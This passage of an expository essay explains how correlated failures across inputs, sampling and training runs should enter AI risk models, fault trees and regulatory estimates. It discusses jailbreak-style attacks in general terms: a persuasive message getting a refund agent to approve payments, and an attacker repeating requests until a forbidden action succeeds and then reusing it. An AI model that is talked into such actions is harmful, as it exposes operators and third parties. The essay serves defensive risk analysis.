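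For the refund agent, a hand-written rule that blocks payments above the limit differs more from the agent than a second language model would. A customer's persuasive message might get both models to approve a payment, but the rule only compares the payment with the limit. It doesn't help with gift returns unless someone writes a rule for those too.

### A second model from another seed

The same formula applies to neural networks if training runs take the place of programming teams. Then θ(x) is the average of q_s(x) over training seeds. In the refund example, one seed in five produces the blind spot, so θ for a gift return is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. It is 0.02 for a request above the limit and 0.001 for a routine request.

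The table shows how often two attempts both fail, averaged over the models the recipe could produce. A single attempt fails on 51 of 10,000 requests.

| Second attempt | Both attempts fail, per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Same model, same sampling seed | 51 |
| Same model, new sample | 21 |
| Model from another training seed | 6 |
| Independent of the first attempt | 0.3 |

Drawing a new sample removes the failures caused by bad luck in sampling, and training with a new seed removes many of those caused by bad luck in training. The gap between 6 and 0.3 is the variance of θ. It remains because gift returns are generally hard for models trained with this recipe, so training more of them the same way would not close it.

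Real networks also share many errors. The small image classifiers that Jordan trained were wrong on about 5.6 percent of test images, and two networks trained the same way disagree about as often as each is wrong. Two networks disagree whenever only one of them is wrong, so at least half of each network's errors must be on images that the other also gets wrong. Both are therefore wrong on at least 2.8 percent of images, compared with 0.3 percent if their errors were independent. This is compatible with Jordan's finding that errors are almost independent, because he compared errors on different images rather than errors by two networks on the same image.

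Averaging language models trained from different seeds also helps only up to a point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several 300-million-weight models and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of models, so two models removed about half of it and ten would remove about 90 percent. They estimated that averaging more models could not bring the loss below 3.34, or below 3.27 with training settings chosen for large groups. Some of the remaining loss comes from text that nobody could predict, so this limit doesn't directly measure the models' shared mistakes.

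Averaging still helped. Three models together did better than 3.43, which the researchers estimated was the best a single model of any size could do with the same training data.

### Models from different companies

A shop could also get its second opinion from another company's model, which has a different design and different training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

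Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes. But mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, because two good models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

The agreement rate also leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this and allows for variation between runs. Two models each answer a question five times, and every answer from one is paired with every answer from the other, which gives 25 pairs. The score is the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is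 wrong. If one model gives a wrong answer twice and the other gives the same wrong answer three times, the score is 6/19, or 32 percent.

Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a vote among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Part of this gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. But if 15 models were each right only 70 percent of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right 95 percent of the time.

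For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar dependence in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If their errors were equally large, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were independent. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong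 in the same direction.

Shared errors can also cause the check that a retry depends on to miss failures. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If the shop uses a second language model to check refunds, the check may catch 90 percent of failures overall but hardly any of those on gift returns.

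Customers and applicants who turn to several companies may meet the same error each time. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor fits for the job, so the difference is not all due to error.

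### Twelve images of one sign

A system may also make many attempts within a single task. For example, one aircraft system uses a neural network to look for a "no entry" sign in 12 successive images. The network is deterministic and has no memory, so whether it misses the sign depends only on the image. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center nevertheless defends setting the network's requirements as if its misses were independent random failures.

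He reasons that random misses fall between the best case, in which the network detects the sign in every image, and the worst case, in which it misses the sign in all of them. Since he derived the permitted miss rate of 10 percent per image from the target of at most two overlooked signs in 10,000, he argues that a network that meets all its requirements will also meet the target.

The argument applies only to setting requirements, so engineers must not assume independence when they verify the network. It also holds only if the miss rate stays constant, and the rate may change if conditions at airports change.

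The method is defensible under these conditions because the requirements include a target for whole signs, and a test on realistic sequences could reveal misses that occur together. Pai describes the requirements based on random misses as the tolerable worst case, but the limit of 10 percent per image does not ensure safety by itself, because the misses may occur on the same signs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the system needs only three detections in the 12 images to recognize a sign. It then overlooks a sign if the network misses it in at least ten images. In every row of the table, the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images on average.

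| Pattern of misses | Probability of overlooking a sign |
|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 5 in a billion |
| 90% of images missed in glare, which affects 5% of approaches, and 5.8% missed otherwise | 4.4% |
| All 12 images missed for one sign in ten, none for the others | 10% |

The system is about 18 million times as likely to overlook a sign when misses are fully dependent as when they are independent. The middle row works like Eckhardt and Lee's model, with the conditions of the approach in place of the input. Misses are independent once the conditions are fixed, but the conditions make some approaches much harder than others.

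If the system is to overlook no more than two signs in 10,000, this kind of glare can occur on at most about one approach in 4,400. Glare that rare would raise the average miss rate per image by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a test that reports only the average would not reveal it.

Engineers therefore need to count approaches when testing the system. By the 3/p rule, they need about 15,000 approaches without an overlooked sign to show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the target. Pai calculates that estimating the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent images. Filming 2,200 approaches would produce that many images, but the images would not be independent. Even if the system overlooked no signs, 2,200 approaches could show only that it overlooks fewer than about 14 in 10,000, seven times the permitted rate.

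## How each source enters a risk model

A risk model combines how often a system will fail with how much harm each failure does. An insurer might use one to price cover for the refund agent's mistakes, and a regulator might use one to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A modeller who enters a single failure rate will get the average number of failures right, but she may badly misjudge the chance of a very bad month, and she can't tell whether a retry would help. For that, she has to model the inputs, the sampling and the training run separately.

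### Three nested loops

She can do this with three loops, one inside another:

1. The outer loop draws the facts that are already fixed but unknown, namely which model the training run produced and which operational profile its inputs will follow.
2. The middle loop draws inputs from that profile.
3. The inner loop runs that model on each input several times and records how often it fails.

Averaging over the middle and inner loops gives one failure frequency, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of that model under that profile. Each pass through the outer loop gives another pfd, so the final result is a distribution over pfds.

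The modeller lists the kinds of model that training might have produced, rather than training a thousand models, and gives each kind a probability and a set of per-input failure probabilities. If she knows the failure probabilities, she can weight them by the profile and add them up instead of running the two inner loops. Otherwise she can use Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the result from repeated random draws. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which a probability distribution replaces each single estimate and a computer runs thousands of trials.

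Suppose the shop starts using its refund agent in a new country. There is still a 20 percent chance that the agent has the blind spot for gift returns. The shop also doesn't know how common gift returns are there. It estimates a 75 percent chance that they make up 1 percent of requests, as before, and a 25 percent chance that they make up 6 percent, with the extra gift returns replacing routine requests. The outer loop then has four possible results.

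| Model | Share of gift returns | Probability | Expected failures in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1% | 60% | 32 |
| Sound | 6% | 20% | 57 |
| Blind spot | 1% | 15% | 127 |
| Blind spot | 6% | 5% | 627 |

The average is 81 failures. If the modeller collapses the loops and treats every request as an independent draw with a 0.81 percent chance of failure, she will predict 81 failures with a standard deviation of 9. More than 200 failures would then seem practically impossible, but their probability in the table is 5 percent. The most likely result, about 32 failures, would also seem practically impossible.

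The same mistake occurs in a simulation if the program draws a new model for every request. The program has to draw the model once and use it for all 10,000 requests.

The separate rows also help the shop decide what to investigate. A few trial gift returns would show which model it has, changing the forecast from 81 failures to 38 if the model is sound or 252 if it has the blind spot. Learning how common gift returns are would change the forecast to 51 or 171. The trial is inexpensive and the shop can run it before launch, so it should come first. The shop could instead send all gift returns to a person who handles them correctly, which would leave about 27 failures in every row.

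### Three systems that fail 1 percent of the time

The middle and inner loops can be merged without harm as long as each request arrives only once. They have to stay separate if the agent may attempt a request again. Three simple systems, each with one source of randomness, show the difference:

- In System I, 1 percent of inputs always fail and the rest never do.
- In System S, every run on every input fails with a probability of 1 percent.
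- In System T, 10 percent of training runs give a model that always fails on 10 percent of inputs. The other runs give a model that never fails.

Each system fails on 1 percent of demands on average. For System T, the average is over all the models that training might have produced, and it equals 0.1 × 0.1.

| | System I | System S | System T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, repeated 100 times, fails at least once | 1% | 63% | 1% |
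| One task fails twice in a row | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| No failure in 1,000 different tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 90% |
| Standard deviation of the failure count in 1,000 different tasks | 3 | 3 | 30 |

In System I, repeating a task does not raise the chance of a failure, because its input either always fails or never does. The chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is therefore the chance of picking a failing input, 1 percent. In System T, it is the chance of getting both a bad model and one of its failing inputs, also 1 percent. In System S, each run is a new draw, so the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent.

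In Systems I and T, the second run always repeats the first, so the chance of two failures in a row stays at 1 percent. In System S, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

With 1,000 different tasks, Systems I and S become indistinguishable. In both, each new task fails with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others, so the chance of no failures is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 percent. The failure count has a variance of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9, and a standard deviation of about 3.

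System T has a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, because it does so only if training produced a good model. The variance of its failure count has two parts. The expected count is 100 for a bad model and 0 for a good one, which contributes 100² × 0.1 × 0.9, or 900. A bad model's count also varies around 100 with a variance of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 90, which contributes 9 because only one model in ten is bad. The total variance is 909, so the standard deviation is about 30 failures.

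A wider spread can raise or lower the chance of exceeding a limit. Suppose the shop can absorb 50 wrong refunds in 1,000. Systems I and S will practically never exceed that, while System T will do so 10 percent of the time. But if the shop can absorb only five, Systems I and S will exceed the limit about 93 percent of the time and System T still only 10 percent. Wilson and colleagues show the same reversal with hiring software. They use the rule that a tool treats a group unfairly if it selects members at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group. More variation makes an unfair result more likely if the expected ratio is 0.85 and less likely if it is 0.75. They also found that studies of such software reported results without an estimate of variability 75 percent of the time.

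### The remedy for each system

A retry cuts System S's failure rate by a factor of 100, provided that a check catches the first failure and the failure does no lasting damage. Without a check, a majority vote among three runs lowers the failure rate to 0.03 percent. Neither method helps Systems I and T, because their second and third runs would only repeat the first.

Somebody has to find the inputs on which System I fails. If they have something in common, as gift returns do, a single rule can send them all to a person. If nothing distinguishes them from ordinary requests, the shop needs either a better model or a component that works differently and fails on other inputs.

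Testing the model before using it reduces the risk for System T, because a bad model has only about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 tests in a row. The same test would be useless for Systems I and S. It would reject about a quarter of their models, even though the replacements would be no better, and the models that passed would still fail 1 percent of the time.

A large company could also divide its monthly requests between two System T models from separate training runs. With 500 tasks each, the chance of about 100 failures falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, because both models would have to be bad. There is an 18 percent chance of about 50 failures and an 81 percent chance of none. The average remains ten, but the chance of having any failures rises from 10 percent to 19 percent.

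The shop has to know which system it has before it can choose a remedy. It could run each of 1,000 tasks twice. With System I, about ten tasks would fail both times and none would fail only once. With System S, about 20 tasks would fail once, and usually none would fail twice. With System T, a good model would pass every task, while a bad one would fail about 100 tasks both times and look the same as a System I with a 10 percent failure rate. The shop would need models from several training runs to see that the recipe usually produces a better one.

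### Places in a fault tree

Engineers often calculate such risks with a fault tree. Basic events at the bottom of the tree each have a probability, and gates show how the events combine. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, so their probabilities multiply if the events are independent. An OR gate requires at least one, so if the events are independent, the probability is one minus the product of the probabilities that each doesn't happen.

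If a network appears in the tree only once, the inputs and the sampling together determine the probability of one basic event. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai uses this approach for an aircraft system that detects "no entry" signs. A faulty alert counts as a minor hazard, which is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis limited the network's contribution to four failures in 10,000 flights, then halved this to two in 10,000 to account for an average of two signs per flight and a flight time of four hours. The basic event is a failure to report a sign after 12 images. Pai calculates its probability from the miss rate per image, treating the misses as independent. No sampling is involved, so the miss rate is the total weight that the profile puts on images of signs that the network misses. For a language model that gets one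 attempt at each request, the basic event's probability would be the weighted average of q(x).

A tree with two copies of a model under an AND gate needs more than that one number. Suppose a wrong refund goes out only if the agent and a second copy of the same model both approve the same request. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. This is right for System S, but for Systems I and T the figure is one in 100, because the second copy always repeats the first copy's mistake.

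Engineers handle this by adding a common-cause term, a separate basic event that makes both components fail. Suppose 0.8 percent of requests defeat both copies, and each copy also fails independently on 0.2 percent of the others. Each copy still fails about 1 percent of the time, but both fail together on 0.8 percent of requests from the common cause and about 0.0004 percent by coincidence. An engineer who left out the common cause and multiplied the two 1 percent rates would underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of 80. Lowering the copies' independent failure rate would hardly reduce that risk.

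In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) handle shared causes similarly, using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probabilities of others. If an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, they suggest drawing an arrow from skill to each of those steps. For events that tend to happen together without a known shared cause, they mention copulas, functions that link events without changing each one's probability.

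The training run enters a fault tree as an uncertain parameter. In System T, there is a 10 percent chance that training produces a bad model, for which the basic event's probability is 10 percent. Otherwise, the event's probability is zero. The modeller has to evaluate the whole tree for each value before averaging the results. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if the agent makes mistakes on both an address change request and a refund request. A bad model makes both mistakes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. If the modeller first averages the parameter to 1 percent and then multiplies, she gets one in 10,000.

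The same model may appear in many parts of a tree, and all of those parts have to use the same draw. Pai's tree has no such uncertain parameter. For future work, he proposes describing the uncertainty in the network's performance with Bayesian prior distributions, which would supply the outer loop.

### Likelihood bands

Most recent frameworks for AI risk deal with large harms, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds on methods used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Its framework is a spreadsheet workbook in which assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and work out step by step how each could lead to harm. They then assign each scenario one of six severity levels and a likelihood band. The bands are deliberately broad,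 because an exact probability for something that has never happened would look more precise than it is.

Systems I, S and T would all fall into the same likelihood band for a failure on one request. Two of the framework's "propagation operators", which describe how harm spreads, come closer to distinguishing them. One is accrual, in which small harms add up as more people use a system. The other is correlation, in which several organisations adopt similar models and therefore make similar mistakes. The framework's example is a group of patients who get worse care from many healthcare providers at once. Accrual can happen with any of the three systems, but correlation requires something shared, such as a set of weights.

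Assessors usually judge the effect of an operator from the available evidence instead of calculating it. They also have to record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how much the result depends on the critical assumptions. They could mention the training run or the sampler in that record, but they aren't required to record how failures vary between runs of one model or between models trained with the same recipe. Two careful assessors could therefore treat the same 1 percent failure rate differently without noticing.

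### One loop over parameters

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two more quantitative proposals. One, by Murray and colleagues, builds detailed scenarios. For a type of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimate these figures for attackers with and without help from AI. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario.

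Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The modellers fit a distribution to each answer. A single Monte Carlo loop then draws one value for every parameter and calculates the result without further randomness. Murray and colleagues state that the spread in results reflects ignorance about the parameters, not variation in outcomes from run to run. They mention a two-level loop that would separate ignorance from variation, but leave it out to keep the first version simple.

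The omission affects what the results mean. Suppose a group makes ten attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and a success costs the victim $10 million. The expected damage is $1 million a year. If the modeller is sure of these numbers, every pass through the loop returns exactly $1 million. But about 90 percent of years would have no damage, and the rest would have at least $10 million.

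The single loop can therefore support a statement about expected annual damage, such as 90 percent confidence that it exceeds some amount. Murray and colleagues also want to state the probability that actual damage in a given year exceeds some amount, which in this example requires an inner loop. The two statements differ less if thousands of independent attacks happen every year and none is enormous. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few very large losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

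The three sources of randomness are hard to find in this method because its estimates already average over most of them. A language model standing in for an expert is told to estimate the mean success rate over attempts that differ in the attacker's skill and the target's defences. The method represents the AI system that helps the attacker by the hardest benchmark task the system can solve more than nine times in ten, so a system that solves that task 95 percent of the time counts the same as one that always solves it. Two models trained with the same recipe also get the same risk estimate if their benchmark results match, even if one would be much more useful to an attacker.

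Sampling can also affect the risk estimates. For the language-model estimators, Murray and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, set the temperature to 1 for more varied answers, and took one estimate per profile. With only one estimate each, nobody can tell whether two "experts" disagree because of their profiles or because of the sampler.

### Steps that succeed together

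A scenario's structure can also hide an outer loop. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the attacker's AI model is equally likely to be good at both, with a 90 percent chance of success on each, or poor at both, with a 10 percent chance on each. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², which is 41 percent. Averaging each step first gives 50 percent per step, and multiplying those averages gives only 25 percent.

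Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But modelling every dependence takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. Murray and colleagues keep some of the dependence by drawing all the parameters in a pass from the same expert, so an expert who thinks highly of AI raises the estimates for every step. This captures the experts' general optimism or pessimism, but not a dependence that every expert overlooked.

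The other proposal in the workshop report is a Bayesian network for deciding whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a limit set by a regulator. The network shows how the conditions of an attack, including the target's defences, depend on each other. According to Jackson and colleagues, it can represent different forms of uncertainty separately. It has difficulty representing feedback, such as defenders responding to attackers, because the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. Its probability tables also grow quickly as causes are added, and an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

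Such a network could represent all three sources. One node would stand for the trained model, with arrows to the result of every task. Each task would have its own input node, and each run would have its own result. In System T, a single model node would affect all 1,000 results, which produces the standard deviation of 30. But Jackson and colleagues describe the proposal without mentioning a node for the training run or repeated attempts at the same input. Like the other two frameworks, the proposal has tools that could separate the three sources but no standard way of doing so.

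### The choice of event

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider may have to estimate the probability of harm without being told which event to count. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain, which could mean that rain falls at some point on 40 percent of such days, or that the chance is 40 percent at any given minute. Under the second reading, they argue, rain at some point during the day is almost certain. Similarly, the probability that one interaction with an AI system causes harm may be tiny, while the probability that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is large.

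The probability that an AI system causes harm in a given year depends on whether the randomness is independent for each interaction or shared across them. Suppose a system has a million interactions a year and causes harm in one in a million on average. If each interaction is an independent draw, the probability of at least one harmful incident during the year is 63 percent. If instead one training run in ten produces a model that causes harm once in 100,000 interactions, and the others produce harmless models, the probability is 10 percent, but a bad model would cause about ten harmful incidents a year.

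A provider therefore has to specify both the event and how events depend on each other. Gasiola and colleagues also point out that, when a probability is uncertain, a cautious assessor can use a high estimate and a lenient assessor a low one. This choice makes no difference for Systems I and S once the failure rate is known, because the rate is 1 percent for every model. For System T, the median failure rate is zero, the average is 1 percent and the 95th percentile is 10 percent. A provider that wanted a lower risk class could accurately report the median. A regulator could prevent this by requiring providers to report the whole distribution, which in this case can be described with two numbers.

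### When the scenario is the largest unknown

Many risk analysts would say that this refinement is wasted on catastrophic risks. The greatest unknowns there are who will try to cause harm, how defenders will respond and whether anyone has thought of the right scenario. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the total risk, because models cover only some possible scenarios. The conclusions can also change greatly across the plausible range of inputs. Nobody can check the forecasts against past catastrophes of this kind, because none has happened.

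Murray and colleagues estimated that a ransomware attacker has a 20 to 90 percent chance of running malicious code on the victim's computers, a 25 to 90 percent chance of gaining administrator rights, and a 75 to 95 percent chance of collecting valuable data. Multiplying the three low values gives about 4 percent and multiplying the three high ones gives 77 percent, so the combined estimate spans a factor of 20. This somewhat overstates the usual range, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low unless their errors have a common cause. Still, these are only three steps of one scenario, and the modellers marked the evidence for each as weak.

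Their test of the review process also suggests that such figures are imprecise. They secretly changed three estimates and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, warning him that some values might be false. He objected to all three changes, which they take as a sign that the process works. But he called the estimate for gaining administrator rights only "a little high" after they had raised it from 70 to 90 percent.

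The objection is largely right for estimates of total risk. If the number of attackers is uncertain by a factor of 100, knowing whether an AI system's failures come from inputs or from sampling will hardly narrow the estimate. The modeller should put the uncertain scenario in the outer loop, along with the unknown model and profile, and spend most of her effort there. The objection is weaker for a refund agent with a year of records, because the shop already knows fairly well what its customers do and what a wrong refund costs.

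People use risk models to choose between safeguards as well as to estimate total damage, even for catastrophic risks. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still agree on which safeguard is best. Likewise, a retry prevents 99 percent of the failures in System S that a check can catch in time, and none of those in System I, whether a failure costs $1,000 or $1 million. The cost does affect whether the retry is worth paying for.

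The source of failure can also change the scenario itself. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts to get a forbidden action out of an AI system that complies 1 percent of the time on average. The expected number of successes is one whether the randomness comes from inputs, sampling or training runs, so a formula that multiplies attempts by an average success rate gives the same result in all three cases.

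| | System I | System S | System T |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success with the same request 100 times | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| At least one success with 100 different requests | 63% | 63% | 10% |
| Chance that a successful request works again | 100% | 1% | 100% |

In System I, an attacker who varies the requests will probably find one that works, and can then reuse it indefinitely or publish it for others. The operator has to find and block that request and any others like it. In System S, a published request is no more likely to work than any other, and limiting the number of attempts is a better defence than blocking requests. In System T, most attackers will fail, but if the operator has a bad model, one request in ten will work every time, and blocking them one by one would take far longer than replacing the model.
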